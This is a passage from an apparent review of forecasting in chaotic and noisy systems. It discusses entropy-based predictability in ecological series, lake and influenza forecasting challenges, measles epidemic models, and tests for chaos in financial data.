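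Researchers calculated the entropy of 461 field and laboratory series, each with between 30 and 197 counts. For each series, they used the first two thirds to choose the settings of an S-map and then forecast the last third. They then checked what accounted for the differences in forecast error between series.

| Property of the series | Share of the variation in forecast error explained |
|---|---|
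| Permutation entropy | 21% |
| Length | 18% |
| Strength of nonlinearity | 6% |
| Embedding dimension | 4% |
| All of these and the minor ones together | 35% |

Series with higher entropy were harder to forecast, as expected, and longer series were easier. More nonlinear series had larger forecast errors. Whether a series came from a laboratory or the field made almost no difference. This is surprising because laboratory counts are usually more accurate.

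Entropy is a useful warning across a large batch of series but a weak guide to any one of them, because it left nearly two thirds of the variation in forecast error unexplained. Both counting errors and real shocks raise it, so a high value doesn't show whether more accurate counts would improve the forecast. In simulations of the logistic map, the link between entropy and forecast error survived counting errors but largely disappeared when process noise was strong. Entropy can also make a regular population look random. If a population alternates between high and low years and an analyst compares counts two years apart, even slight noise brings the entropy close to 1.

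The forecasts were modestly accurate. Pennekamp and colleagues divided each series' typical error by the range of its observed values, and the median was 0.19. For normally distributed values, always forecasting the average would give about 0.22 if the range covers 50 counts and 0.28 if it covers only the 17 held out. Many populations have occasional large peaks, which would lower these two figures, so the typical forecast may have been only slightly better than always forecasting the average. Pennekamp and colleagues did not compare the forecasts for the 461 series with a baseline. They compared methods only for a laboratory population of single-celled predators, where the nonlinear and linear forecasts were about equally good and both beat the average.

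In *Detecting stochasticity in population time series*, Che-Castaldo, Lynch and colleagues later turned the same measure into a test of whether a population record is more predictable than white noise, a series of unrelated random values. Forecasters need to answer this more basic question before asking whether the population is chaotic.

### Forecasts made before the data existed

All of these tests used existing records. Even if researchers hold out the last years, they can choose a method knowing how similar records turned out, which they can't do when forecasting data that nobody has collected yet.

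The Ecological Forecasting Initiative has run a challenge of this kind since 2021, using the lakes, rivers and forests monitored by the US National Ecological Observatory Network. Anyone can submit a forecast, which must include its uncertainty, and the organisers score it as the measurements come in. In *What can we learn from 100,000 freshwater forecasts?*, Olsson, Carey and colleagues (2025) analysed the 100,475 forecasts submitted for 2023, which were of surface water temperature and dissolved oxygen at seven lakes. Each forecast covered the next 30 days. Teams that missed a day could submit that day's forecast later, but only using data that had been available on that day.

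The main baseline was the average for the same date in earlier years. At every range beyond the first three days, it beat a forecast that repeated the last observation. The score was a generalisation of average absolute error that also penalises too much or too little certainty.

Ten of 29 models beat the seasonal baseline for temperature and six of 15 did so for oxygen. The temperature models differed by type:

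| Type of model | Submitted | Beat the seasonal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 8 | 4 |
| Machine learning | 3 | 3 |
| Combinations of several models | 4 | 2 |
| Statistical | 13 | 1 |

The margins were small. The best model, a mechanistic one that calculates how heat flows through a lake, improved the score by an average of 0.22 °C over the 30 days. For oxygen, the improvements ranged from 0.01 to 0.08 milligrams per litre.

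The models' advantage over the baseline was larger at short range. Two combinations of models were about 0.6 °C better than the baseline at the start, but 0.24 °C and 0.32 °C worse after 30 days. On average, the ten successful models lost their advantage between 15 and 25 days ahead. The best mechanistic model was the most accurate of all the models for 16 days and beat the baseline for 19. Only XGBoost, a machine-learning method, beat the baseline for the whole month.

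Nine of the ten successful models used forecasts of air temperature, so how far ahead they could predict depended partly on how far ahead the weather could be forecast. Weather forecasts lose much of their skill after about ten days, and the mechanistic models got worse over the same period. However, ten models that included air temperature failed to beat the baseline.

Skill also depended on the year. The models did best at two lakes in North Dakota, where they beat the baseline for all 30 days. Both lakes were warmer in 2023 than in earlier years, especially in May and June, so the average of those earlier years was a poor forecast. At four of the other lakes, where conditions were closer to normal, the advantage lasted between one and 12 days. A high skill score can therefore result from an unusual year, when the baseline forecasts poorly, as well as from a good model. A model that appears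 to add nothing in a normal year may still be useful in an unusual one.

The models that failed often gave forecasts that were too certain. Many allowed only for error in the weather forecast and left out error in the model itself. According to Olsson and colleagues, Wheeler and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in another round of the challenge, on when deciduous forests come into leaf in spring. Forecasts that used other variables as inputs were overconfident at short range.

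### Algae, penguins, beetles and ticks

Water temperature is a poor test of ideas about chaotic populations because a lake's surface temperature mostly follows the weather, and small differences in it tend to fade. The lake challenge also collected forecasts of chlorophyll, a measure of the amount of algae, but Olsson and colleagues left them out because of problems with the data.

The challenge also has rounds on beetle communities and tick populations. The Ecological Forecasting Initiative's *NSF Annual Report Year 5* (2025) lists two papers on forecasts from the challenge, the one on lakes and the one on leaf-out, and neither is about animals.

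In another study, ecologists forecast the density of a toxin-producing cyanobacterium, one of the photosynthetic bacteria that can form surface scums, in a low-nutrient lake. They compared 13 models using weekly samples from several summers. One week ahead, adding physical measurements such as water temperature did not improve on a simple model that used last week's density. Four weeks ahead, water temperature helped. Even the best models had wide uncertainty and missed the rare peaks, which matter most to lake managers. Most of the uncertainty came from imperfect knowledge of the current density and error in the models' rules.

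Olsson and colleagues report that in a 2018 competition to forecast yearly penguin numbers up to three years ahead, models with no biological content beat mechanistic ones. This agrees with the comparison of more than two thousand vertebrate records and with the cyanobacteria forecasts one week ahead. Mechanistic models did better at the lakes, where the physics of heat is well known and the weather forecast supplies new information. The difference is probably that nobody has an equation for penguin numbers as reliable as the one for how a lake warms.

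### Does diversity make a community harder to forecast?

May's 1972 argument implies that communities with more species and strong interactions should be less stable, and ecologists have often assumed they are also harder to predict. In *Mixed Evidence for Species Diversity Affecting Ecological Forecasts*, Limberger, Daugaard and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by changing the number of species directly.

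Limberger and colleagues set up 30 bottles of algae and ciliates (single-celled organisms that eat algae, bacteria or one another). They chose 15 combinations of 7, 10 or 14 species from a pool of 18 and put each combination in two bottles. One bottle had constant bright light. In the other, the light stayed bright for three months, declined for three months and stayed dim for three. They sampled all the bottles three times a week for 41 weeks, and added ten individuals of each species every three weeks so that species could return after dying out.

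Researchers fitted five forecasting methods, including simplex projection, a linear model and neural networks, to the first 111 time points, then forecast each of the last 12 points from the one before. They scaled the errors so that always forecasting the average would give an error of 1. For simplex projection in constant light, the error for a species was about 0.69, so the forecasts explained roughly half of the variance.

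Each extra species raised this error by an estimated 0.056 in constant light (95% confidence interval −0.008 to 0.121) and lowered it by 0.046 in declining light (−0.110 to 0.010 for the change in error). Both estimates were uncertain, but the evidence that the two effects differed was a little stronger (p = 0.036), and all five methods gave a similar result. Some species died out, so the bottles typically held between three and eight. Going from three species to eight would raise the error by about 0.28 in constant light and lower it by about 0.23 in declining light. These effects would be large if they were real, but the experiment was too small to measure them precisely.

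Limberger and colleagues suggested an explanation, which they called speculative, for the results under declining light. Some species declined steadily as the light faded, so their next count depended more on the last one. In the bottles with the fewest species, only one species ate algae. When it collapsed or suddenly multiplied, the algae changed abruptly in a way that had not appeared in the earlier record. In bottles with more species, another consumer took over.

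Total biomass and oxygen were no easier to forecast than single species, and with most methods diversity made no difference to how well they could be forecast. This is evidence against the idea that whole-community totals are generally more predictable, which the evolving model of Petchey and colleagues had supported. The experiment may make the communities look easier to forecast than they were, because the researchers did not forecast species that had died out in a bottle, and forecasts tend to miss extinctions. On this evidence, managers have no reason to expect a forecast to fail merely because a community has many species.

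### Were chaotic populations easier or harder to forecast?

In *Chaos is not rare in natural ecosystems*, Rogers and colleagues left out each count in turn and predicted it from the rest of the series. The chaotic series varied more than the others, yet the predictions explained slightly more of their variance. This is consistent with theory, because chaos has little time to amplify errors in a forecast one step ahead.

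The method used to identify chaos probably contributed as well. If a population fluctuates so randomly that the fitted model can't predict it, the slopes that the Jacobian method uses are close to zero, the exponent comes out strongly negative, and the series is classified as non-chaotic. The non-chaotic group therefore includes unpredictable series as well as steady ones. Comparing chaotic populations with stable populations that have the same amount of noise might give a different result.

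Explained variance can also overstate a forecast's skill, because it compares the forecast only with the average of the series. In the slowly fading series with a² = 0.88, forecasting "same as last time" explains 87.6% of the variance one step ahead, almost as much as the best possible forecast, although for the noisy tent map it does worse than forecasting the average. Many plankton series have seasonal peaks, so forecasting the usual value for the month might also do well, and explained variance would not show whether a model did any better than that.

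Pennekamp and colleagues found larger errors for more nonlinear series, which seems to conflict with this because most of the chaotic series in the 2022 count were strongly nonlinear. But nonlinear series need not be chaotic, and the two tests differ. When researchers leave out one count at a time, they can fit the model to the years on both sides of it. Forecasting the last third of a record is harder, because conditions may have changed and they can fit the model only to older data, but it is closer to what a manager has to do. Flexible models fitted to short records can also treat noise as a curved rule, which would produce both a high estimate of nonlinearity and poor forecasts.

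Turchin's voles fit the pattern Rogers and colleagues found, since the northern populations were closer to chaos and easier to forecast than the southern ones. But neither Rogers and colleagues nor Pennekamp and colleagues compared chaotic and non-chaotic populations against forecasts that repeat the last count or use a seasonal average, tested on final years held out from the data. Until someone does, the evidence supports the view that chaotic populations are slightly easier to forecast one count ahead, but doesn't show how long that advantage lasts.

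## Measles, influenza and other epidemics

Measles comes close to allowing a direct comparison between chaotic and regular populations, because before vaccination it followed a regular two-year cycle in some cities and an irregular course in others. Health authorities in Britain and the United States recorded cases for decades, and the disease spreads in an unusually simple way. It passes directly from person to person, and one infection gives lifelong immunity, so new susceptible people arrive mainly through births, which governments also record. Transmission rises and falls every year because children mix more during school terms than in the holidays.

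Measles persists only in cities with at least 250,000 to 500,000 people, according to *Predictability in a highly stochastic system*. In smaller towns it dies out and has to return from elsewhere, so the timing of outbreaks is largely a matter of chance.

### How school terms produce cycles or chaos

The standard model sorts people into four groups: susceptible (S), exposed (E, infected but not yet infectious), infectious (I) and recovered (R). In a population of constant size N, these SEIR equations are

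dS/dt = μN − β(t)·S·I/N − μS

dE/dt = β(t)·S·I/N − (σ + μ)·E

dI/dt = σE − (γ + μ)·I

dR/dt = γI − μR

β(t) = β₀·(1 + α·cos 2πt)

Here μ is the rate of births and deaths, σ the rate at which exposed people become infectious, and γ the rate of recovery. The contact rate β varies over the year (t is in years), and α sets the size of the seasonal swing.

Researchers who fit measles records often use a shorter version with steps of two weeks, roughly the time from one case to the next:

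I(t+1) = β(t)·I(t)·S(t)/N

S(t+1) = S(t) + births − I(t+1)

Each case now infects β·S/N others, where S/N is the susceptible share of the population. Suppose that β is 16 in term time and that a large epidemic has left 5% of a city susceptible. Cases can increase only when the susceptible share is above 1/16, or 6.25%. If births add 2% of the population each year, the share a year later is 7%, and each case infects 1.12 others. Cases roughly triple over ten steps, which makes a small epidemic. If that epidemic infects 0.5% of the city, the share the following year is 8.5%, and cases would multiply about twentyfold over ten steps if the share stayed there. Large and small epidemics then alternate. A higher birth rate can replace enough susceptible children for a large epidemic every year, as happened in Britain during the baby boom of the late 1940s. Vaccination works like a lower birth rate,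 as *Seasonality and the persistence and invasion of measles* points out, and it has often lengthened the time between epidemics.

In 1984 Joan Aron and Ira Schwartz showed that a stronger seasonal swing makes the SEIR model's cycles double in length repeatedly, as the logistic map's do when r rises, and that this can lead to chaos. The summer holiday is one thing that can make a small difference grow. An epidemic that starts slightly early may run its course before the schools close, while one that starts slightly later is cut short, leaving many more children to infect in the autumn.

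Some features of an epidemic can be predictable even when it is chaotic. *Seasonal synchronization and unpredictability in epidemic models with waning immunity* (Eclerová, Sen and Přibylová, 2025) describes a model in which immunity wears off and infections last longer once health care is overloaded, with values chosen to resemble COVID-19. With a seasonal swing of 60%, the model produced one winter epidemic a year. Reducing the swing to about 40% gave a two-year pattern, and further reductions led to chaos. Below 23% the outbreaks became quasiperiodic. Large outbreaks came mostly in winter in the chaotic range, but could come at any time of year in the quasiperiodic range. A hospital planner might therefore find the chaotic epidemics easier to prepare for than the quasiperiodic ones, even without knowing how large the next one would be.

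### Two explanations for irregular measles

The argument for chaos in epidemics began in the mid-1980s with Schaffer and Kot's plots of measles in Baltimore. In 1988 Lars Olsen, Schaffer and a colleague extended it to six childhood diseases in Copenhagen, and in 1990 Sugihara and May's forecasts of measles in New York seemed to support it. The seasonal SEIR model also provided a mechanism for chaos, which no one had for lynx or thrips populations.

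That mechanism had another problem besides the objection that a noisy cycle could produce similar plots. With a seasonal swing large enough for chaos, the simulated epidemics were so severe that hardly anyone was infectious between them. In a real city, a few chance recoveries would then end transmission, and measles would vanish until someone brought it back, but measles persisted in large cities.

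Epidemics can be irregular even when the underlying cycle is regular. Bjørnstad and Grenfell, in *Noisy Clockwork*, describe how small random disturbances can push a population towards states where it may linger, though it would not settle there without noise. If those states form a complicated pattern, the population's behaviour may bear no relation to the stable cycle its equations predict. Rand and Wilson made this kind of argument for epidemics in 1991, using the term "chaotic stochasticity".

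*Noise and Nonlinearity in Measles Epidemics* (Ellner, Bailey and colleagues, 1998) used "semimechanistic" models, which kept the well-established parts of the biology and fitted flexible surfaces to the records for the rates whose exact form was unknown. For measles, the well-established part is mostly that births add susceptible children and infections remove them. The uncertain part is how the infection rate depends on the numbers of susceptible and infectious people.

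These models forecast held-out data better than the fully mechanistic and purely statistical models that earlier researchers had used. The long-run Lyapunov exponents were very close to zero, but local exponents varied between strongly negative and strongly positive, and every data set contained statistically significant periods of short-term chaos. Ellner and his colleagues concluded that this local variation describes measles better than a single classification as chaotic or not chaotic. Turchin and Ellner later found a very similar result for voles.

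### Measles in American cities

The two sides had drawn partly on data from different places. Baltimore and New York were prominent in the early case for chaos, while much of the evidence for regular cycles came from England and Wales. *Persistent Chaos of Measles Epidemics in the Prevaccination United States* (Dalziel, Bjørnstad and colleagues, 2016) compared the two countries by fitting the two-week model to 40 American cities for 1920–1940 and 40 British cities for 1944–1964, using recorded births and a separate seasonal pattern of transmission for each city.

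Measles epidemics in the British cities mostly followed a two-year cycle. Most American cities had larger, less frequent epidemics at intervals that changed unpredictably. The fitted exponents were negative in every British city and positive in most American ones. The difference in the years covered does not explain this contrast, because other records show that London's measles was already on a two-year cycle between the wars.

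Dalziel and his co-workers traced the difference to the summer, when transmission stayed low for longer in American cities. Longer school holidays were probably the reason, although the team had no historical school calendars to check this. In simulations based on Los Angeles, lengthening the low period produced chaos without increasing the seasonal swing in transmission, and so without the deep troughs that had counted against the older model. Measles rarely died out in cities of more than about 300,000 people in either country. In Niger, where seasonal migration causes very large swings in transmission, the fitted equations are chaotic, but measles repeatedly disappears after its epidemics.

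This is the best evidence so far for chaos in a natural population, because it has a known mechanism and a contrast between two large groups of cities. The exponents still describe fitted equations, which leave out much, including age. Simulations without noise reproduced 20 years of epidemics in many cities, but their seasonal patterns came from those same 20 years, so the match is not a forecast. The match also suggests the chaos was mild, because a simulation without noise could not track a strongly chaotic city for so long.

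Cities with similar epidemic records can differ in how predictable they are. Measles in New York had a mostly two-year rhythm, much like London's. Slightly changing the starting numbers of susceptible and infected people changed the rhythm in the New York model, while the London model returned to its two-year cycle from a wide range of starting points. Nobody can count susceptible people directly, so a long-range forecast for New York would have relied on an estimate that was never accurate enough.

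### How far ahead measles can be forecast

Lau, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing and linking machine learning and semi-mechanistic models*, tested short-range forecasts on both countries using the two-week model and the LASSO, a linear regression that sets the coefficients of unhelpful variables to zero. The LASSO used the logarithms of past cases and births over five years and had no information about who was susceptible.

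A regression and a mechanistic model, both trained on data from 1944–1951, were about equally accurate in forecasting London's epidemics up to 1964. Both generally became less accurate from around 16 weeks ahead. The regression needed records from eight cities to match the mechanistic model. When it had only London's record, the mechanistic model was clearly better, so knowing the mechanism improved the forecasts roughly as much as adding records from seven other cities.

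The regression's coefficients show why it worked. The coefficient for cases two weeks earlier was slightly below 1, as in the mechanistic model. Coefficients for the rest of the past year were mostly negative, because the children infected then were now immune, and those for two and three years earlier were positive, which reflects the seasons. Trained only on data from 1944–1946, when London had epidemics every year, the regression still forecast the switch to a two-year cycle in 1950.

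In New York, the regression may have done better than the mechanistic model over horizons of up to 16 weeks. London after vaccination was harder to forecast. Both methods struggled to forecast more than eight weeks ahead there in 1985–1994, when many two-week periods had no cases and chance must have mattered much more. Useful forecasts of measles several weeks ahead are evidently possible despite chaos. But the researchers compared the methods only with each other, and not with repeating the count from two years earlier, which is an obvious baseline in a city with a two-year cycle and a hard one to beat.

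### Entropy and the limits of outbreak forecasts

Scarpino and Petri (2019), in *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks*, asked whether there is a general limit to how well outbreaks can be predicted. They took weekly American records of nine diseases, including measles, influenza, polio and gonorrhoea, and measured predictability as one minus the permutation entropy, so pure noise scores near zero.

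Over the length of a single outbreak, most diseases looked predictable. As the record grew longer, every disease became less predictable, at a rate that depended on the disease. A system with fixed rules, even a chaotic one, does not become less predictable in this way, because a longer record contains the same mixture of patterns or reveals them better. Scarpino and Petri therefore inferred that the rules change as people alter their behaviour and outbreaks move through different social networks. On this view, changing conditions are the main obstacle to long-range epidemic forecasts, and chaos is secondary.

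Their measure has weaknesses as a limit on forecasting. It uses only the order of the values, and they did not compare it with the errors of any actual forecast. They also found that measles in the United States became less predictable after vaccination began, and argued that falling case numbers could not explain this because the measure ignores the size of the counts. That argument is not convincing, because chance typically moves a state's weekly count by about 5% when 400 cases are expected but by about 50% when four are expected, which constantly changes the order of neighbouring weeks. *Predictability limit of partially observed systems* supports this objection. It kept only a sample of the reported infections for eight of the same diseases and found that permutation entropy rose as the sample shrank. Some of the apparent limit may therefore come from small numbers and incomplete reporting.

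### Influenza and COVID-19 admissions

*Forecastability of infectious disease time series* (White and León, 2026) compared entropy with forecast errors. It used spectral entropy, which measures how evenly a series' variation is spread across regular waves of different lengths. Forecastability is 100% if one wave accounts for all the variation and 0% if all waves contribute equally, as in white noise. A series whose variation is spread evenly over 13 of 52 possible waves would score 1 − ln 13/ln 52, or 35%.

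The forecastability of influenza admissions in California ranged from 19.5% in the 2021–22 season to 41.6% in 2017–18. It was higher in seasons with higher peaks, and peak height accounted for 81% of the variation between seasons. Forecastability was also higher for large populations. For COVID-19 admissions in the 2022–23 season, it was 10% in Idaho and 30% for the whole country.

Larger states probably score higher because chance variation averages out when hospitals admit more patients. Scores also rose when White and León smoothed the data over more days. With weekly instead of daily records, the link between population size and forecastability was significant in only one of four combinations of disease and season. The link was also weaker and less consistent for the share of emergency visits due to each disease, which is smoother to begin with. A small state's low score may therefore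 reflect noisy data as much as an epidemic that is hard to forecast.

White and León tested the score using archived forecasts made one to four weeks ahead for every state. The forecasts came from the ensemble, which takes the median of many teams' forecasts, and from a baseline whose central forecast repeats last week's value. The table shows how much the error of the central forecast changed with each extra percentage point of forecastability.

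| Disease and season | Ensemble | Same as last week |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, 2022–23 | −0.86% | −1.01% |
| COVID-19, 2023–24 | −0.46% | −0.59% |
| Influenza, 2022–23 | −0.64% (not significant) | −0.43% (not significant) |
| Influenza, 2023–24 | −0.69% | −0.49% |

White and León wrote that the baseline's performance showed no such relationship with forecastability, but by this measure the baseline improved about as much as the ensemble. A smoother series is easier to forecast by any method, including the simplest. The claim holds up better for a score that also accounts for the stated uncertainty, and the ensemble's advantage over the baseline grew with forecastability in all four cases. So the entropy score indicates where skilled forecasters can improve on the baseline. White and León calculated it from complete seasons, though, so it can be used to explain a bad year afterwards but not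 yet to predict one at the start.

Influenza models have had difficulty beating a baseline forecast that hospital admissions will be the same as last week. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs FluSight, a yearly challenge in which teams forecast admissions during the season. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, only six of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 did in the second. The ensemble, which combines the teams' forecasts, ranked second in the first season and fifth in the second. The first season was also California's least forecastable. Forecasts lost skill from one week to four weeks ahead and were poor when admissions changed quickly, which is when hospitals need them most.

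*Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* (Redman and Mullany, 2026) describes a delay-embedding method entered in the 2024–25 challenge. Each week, the method fitted a linear rule to how the patterns in recent admissions changed, then used that rule to forecast future admissions. The forecasts were good early and late in the season but far too high around the peak, and over the whole season they were worse than the baseline. A few weeks of growth contain little sign that the growth is about to stop, so a rule fitted to them can easily overshoot. In Canada, the method was the best of the few with enough submitted forecasts. Redman and Mullany later added a search for similar periods in earlier seasons. This reduced the overshoot, but they tested it only on data they already had.

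### A claim of weak chaos in influenza

In *Chaotic and Stochastic Components in an Influenza Surveillance Series*, Goncalves and Rouco (2026) reported a chaotic attractor in the weekly share of influenza tests that were positive across the Northern Hemisphere from January 2009 to March 2025. They represented each week by two values eleven weeks apart and estimated Lyapunov exponents between 0.0007 and 0.0010.

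One reviewer, Bobrova (2026), objected in *Peer Review of “Chaotic and Stochastic Components in an Influenza Surveillance Series”* that an exponent of only about 0.001 may be statistically indistinguishable from noise in which past values influence later ones for a long time. She asked for tests against surrogate data and comparisons with standard forecasting methods.

In *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews of “Chaotic and Stochastic Components”*, Goncalves and Rouco (2026) added tests against two kinds of surrogate data, with 999 series of each kind. One kind had the same long-lasting correlations as the real data, and the other had these correlations and also matched the data more closely. The exponents of the real data differed from those of both kinds, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.011. Goncalves and Rouco acknowledged that the accuracy score in their first draft had measured how well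 the model fitted data it had already seen, and they replaced it with scores for forecasts of new weeks.

The new tests make it unlikely that the influenza series is just linear noise, but they don't establish chaos. Influenza spends months near zero and then rises to a sharp peak, so any realistic epidemic model, including one with a stable yearly cycle, would differ from linear noise. The series also includes the COVID-19 lockdowns, when influenza almost vanished, and surrogates of this kind are only valid if conditions stay the same.

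The reported exponent also explains little about the limits of the forecasts. If 0.001 is a rate per week, a small error takes about 13 years to double, in a record only 16 years long, and grows by 0.4% over four weeks. The typical error of the study's best forecasts grew by more than 80% between one and five weeks ahead, so new shocks or faults in the models must have caused nearly all of that growth.

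Their own comparison of methods points the same way. It shows the share of variance that each explained on new data.

| Weeks ahead | Nearest past patterns | Linear regression | Boosted decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 92% | 86% |
| 2 | 76% | 86% | 85% |
| 3 | 74% | 80% | 82% |
| 4 | 72% | 75% | 78% |
| 5 | 69% | 71% | 73% |

Matching past patterns, the method used earlier to find the attractor, did worse than linear regression at every forecast range. The nonlinear decision trees beat linear regression from the third week on, by two or three percentage points. The comparison omits two simple forecasts, last week's value and the usual value for the time of year, either of which might explain much of the variance in such a smooth, seasonal series. The finding that forecast errors came in bursts during outbreaks is more useful in practice, because it means that forecasters should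 widen their stated uncertainty when influenza is rising.

### Matching the shape of COVID-19 waves

Wu, Rai and Weber (2026), in *Model-free prognostication of non-linear time series*, used correlation to find similar patterns in the logarithm of daily COVID-19 cases, averaged over seven days. For each forecast, they searched the record for the four successive values most strongly correlated with the latest four, then added the change that followed the earlier values to the current level. Because correlation ignores size, a small wave can help forecast a large one with the same shape.

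Correlation ignores steepness as well. On a logarithmic scale, cases that grow by a steady 1% a day form a straight line, and so do cases that grow by 30% a day. The two lines correlate perfectly, so the method cannot identify the right one. Simplex projection, which measures distance, would distinguish them.

Wu and colleagues reported that their method had smaller errors than four standard methods, including ARIMA, a widely used family of linear models. The comparison covered Germany and Australia, the two countries out of ten where their method had worked best. It did not include a baseline that repeats the last observed value, which would be strong here because successive seven-day averages share six of their seven days. According to the written procedure, the method used its own forecasts as input for the whole test period, 130 to 222 days. It placed some peaks within one to three days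 of the true date. That accuracy would be astonishing months ahead, but it is about what one would expect from forecasts updated daily with the real counts. Until someone repeats the test with a stated horizon and a simple baseline, it provides little evidence of how far ahead COVID-19 could be forecast.

### Borrowing records from other ponds

New diseases have no past seasons to search, but records from other places might fill the gap, as they did for the regression in London. Paplauskas (2026), in *Borrowing Data From Other Populations to Forecast Epidemic Size*, tested this on water fleas (*Daphnia magna*) and a bacterium that sterilises them. He used weekly counts over four seasons from 20 outdoor tanks of 1,000 litres, each started with the same 12 genetic types of water flea and the same dose of the parasite. Epidemics usually peaked in the warmest weeks, but the share of animals infected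 at the peak ranged from under 10% to almost 100%.

He trained each method on the first three years and forecast all 26 weeks of the fourth. The baseline repeated an earlier season, and the alternatives were ARIMA and a regression on water temperature. Each method used either the tank's own record, the average of the other 19 tanks, or an average that gave more weight to tanks with similar temperatures.

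Neither ARIMA nor the temperature regression was reliably better than the baseline at forecasting the share or number of animals infected. The regression forecast the number of healthy animals better than the baseline, but it used the fourth year's actual temperatures, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Borrowed records reduced ARIMA's errors for all three quantities and the baseline's errors for the share infected, but made no difference to the regression. Weighting by temperature did not improve on a simple average.

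Part of the gain may come from averaging over years rather than from the other tanks. When the baseline used a tank's own record, it repeated only the third year, but the borrowed version averaged three years from 19 tanks, which would smooth out one odd season. The tanks were also nearly ideal for sharing data, since they began with identical animals and parasites. Paplauskas left out the seasons in which a tank had no epidemic, so his results apply only once an outbreak is under way. Managers facing a new disease in wild populations often need to know first whether there will be an outbreak.

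## Financial and economic series

Short records and observation error hamper ecologists. Exchanges, by contrast, record each price exactly, so there is almost no observation error, and some series contain millions of prices. If these two problems were the main obstacle to finding chaos, it would be easiest to find in markets.

### Why economists looked for chaos

In the 1980s most economists treated price changes as essentially random. According to the efficient markets hypothesis, traders already act on everything they know, so only news can move a price, and nobody can predict news. Prices should then follow a random walk. Chaos offered another explanation, that a fixed rule could produce changes that look random. Anyone who found such a rule could forecast prices a short way ahead. *Martingales, Nonlinearity, and Chaos* (Barnett and Serletis, 1998) contrasts the two views.

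There were theoretical reasons to expect such rules. Some market models contain both chartists, who extrapolate recent trends, and fundamentalists, who expect prices to return to an underlying value. Manzan et al. (2007) note that the interaction between these traders generates complex price movements from within the market. LeBaron (1994), in *Chaos and Nonlinear Forecastability in Economics and Finance*, similarly asked how much of the business cycle comes from outside shocks and how much from the economy's own structure, a question ecologists were also asking about vole populations.

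In 1986 William Barnett and Ping Chen reported chaos in an index of the money supply. Other economists judged the claim premature, and Barnett's later work weakened it. The index still seemed to contain some unexplained nonlinear structure.

### The Brock, Dechert and Scheinkman test

The economists William Brock, W. Davis Dechert and José Scheinkman devised the BDS test, which checks whether the values in a series are independent of one another. Like the correlation dimension, it is based on counting close pairs of points.

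1. Choose a distance ε, often one standard deviation of the series, and a run length m, usually between 2 and 8.
2. Find C₁, the fraction of all pairs of values that lie within ε of each other.
3. Find C_m, the fraction of all pairs of runs in which each of the m values lies within ε of its counterpart.
4. Compare C_m with C₁ multiplied by itself m times. If the values are independent, the two should be nearly equal, because closeness on one day has no bearing on closeness the next.
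5. Divide the difference by its standard error. For a long independent series the result follows the standard normal distribution, so a value above 2 or 3 is evidence against independence.

The tent map illustrates what the test detects. With ε = 0.1, about 19% of pairs of its values are close, the same share as for independent random numbers spread evenly over its range. If the values were independent, 3.6% of pairs of two-value runs would be close at both positions (0.19 × 0.19). For the tent map, the share is 10.3%, because close states have close successors.

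Changes in volatility, the typical size of price movements, can produce the same kind of result without chaos. Suppose that a share's daily changes have a standard deviation of 0.5% in long calm spells and 2% in equally long wild spells, and that the direction of every change is a coin toss. With ε = 1%, about 47% of pairs of days are close, so if days were independent, about 22% of pairs of two-day runs would be close. The true figure is 27%, because calm days usually follow calm days. A year of daily prices would be enough for the test to reject independence, although nobody could forecast whether the share would rise or fall.

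Economists often describe such spells with a GARCH model, in which the variance of the next change depends on the present variance and on the size of the latest change. For example:

next variance = 1 + 0.1 × (latest change)² + 0.8 × (present variance)

The long-run average variance here is 10. A change of 10, roughly three standard deviations, raises the next day's variance from 10 to 19, and the effect fades over the following weeks.

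To exclude linear patterns, economists usually fit a linear model and then apply the BDS test to its errors. Any dependence that remains should be nonlinear. LeBaron, who helped develop the test, wrote that it "is not a test for chaos." To show chaos in the same way, economists would have to remove every possible non-chaotic pattern, and nobody knows how to do that.

### Dependence in stock returns

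In *Nonlinear Dynamics and Stock Returns*, Scheinkman and LeBaron (1989) studied weekly returns on a broad index of American shares. They used algorithms designed to separate chaotic series from random ones, and related statistical tests, and found evidence of nonlinear dependence. This ruled out the simplest random walk, in which all the shocks are independent, but not one in which the typical size of the shocks changes over time.

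David Hsieh, a finance researcher (not the ecologist who studied short records), took up that distinction in 1991. He also rejected the hypothesis that weekly stock returns are independent, and looked for the cause of the dependence. Economic conditions that changed over the years could have produced it, but he also found dependence within shorter periods and in prices taken every 15 minutes. If the cause were chaos, similar past patterns should have helped to predict the next return, but regressions fitted to the nearest patterns forecast no better than a random walk. He concluded that the main cause was changing volatility.

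Later studies mostly reached the same conclusion. Chen et al. (2001) described a consensus that the search for simple chaos in financial data had failed, and noted that GARCH models capture much of the dependence. Ashley and Patterson (2010), in *A Test of the GARCH(1, 1) Specification for Daily Stock Returns*, tested whether a GARCH model could reproduce several kinds of nonlinear dependence in a daily index, and could not reject the model. Chaos is therefore not needed to explain those features, though the result does not prove that the model is right.

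### A blind competition between tests

The disputes over money and share prices might have arisen because the tests disagreed. Barnett, Gallant and colleagues (1997) checked this in *A Single-Blind Controlled Competition Among Tests for Nonlinearity and Chaos*, using series whose rules they knew. Two organisers generated one series of 380 values and one of 2,000 from each of five rules. They emailed the series to specialists without saying what they were or that the same rules had generated both lengths. Experts with reputations to protect ran four of the five tests, and one of the organisers ran the fifth, the BDS test, using its inventors' standard program.

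Barnett and colleagues generated data from a chaotic logistic map, a linear process, and three random processes that were nonlinear but not chaotic, two of which had changing volatility. They judged each statistical test only on the question it was designed to answer.

| Test | What it looks for | Correct, 380 values | Correct, 2,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov exponent from a fitted neural network | Chaos | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
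| Kaplan's test | Any nonlinearity | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| White's test | Nonlinearity in the average next value | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| BDS, after a linear fit | Any nonlinearity | 2 of 5, 3 unclear | 5 of 5 |
| Hinich's test | One particular kind of nonlinearity | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5, 1 unclear |

Kaplan's test checks whether the most similar patterns in a series have closer next values than those in linear surrogate series. Hinich's test failed to detect nonlinearity in the chaotic series, even with 2,000 noise-free values. White's test wrongly found nonlinearity in the longer linear series.

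Only the neural network method of Nychka and colleagues tested for chaos directly. It was also fairly accurate. For the linear series, it gave estimates of −0.054 and −0.038, and the true exponent was −0.044.

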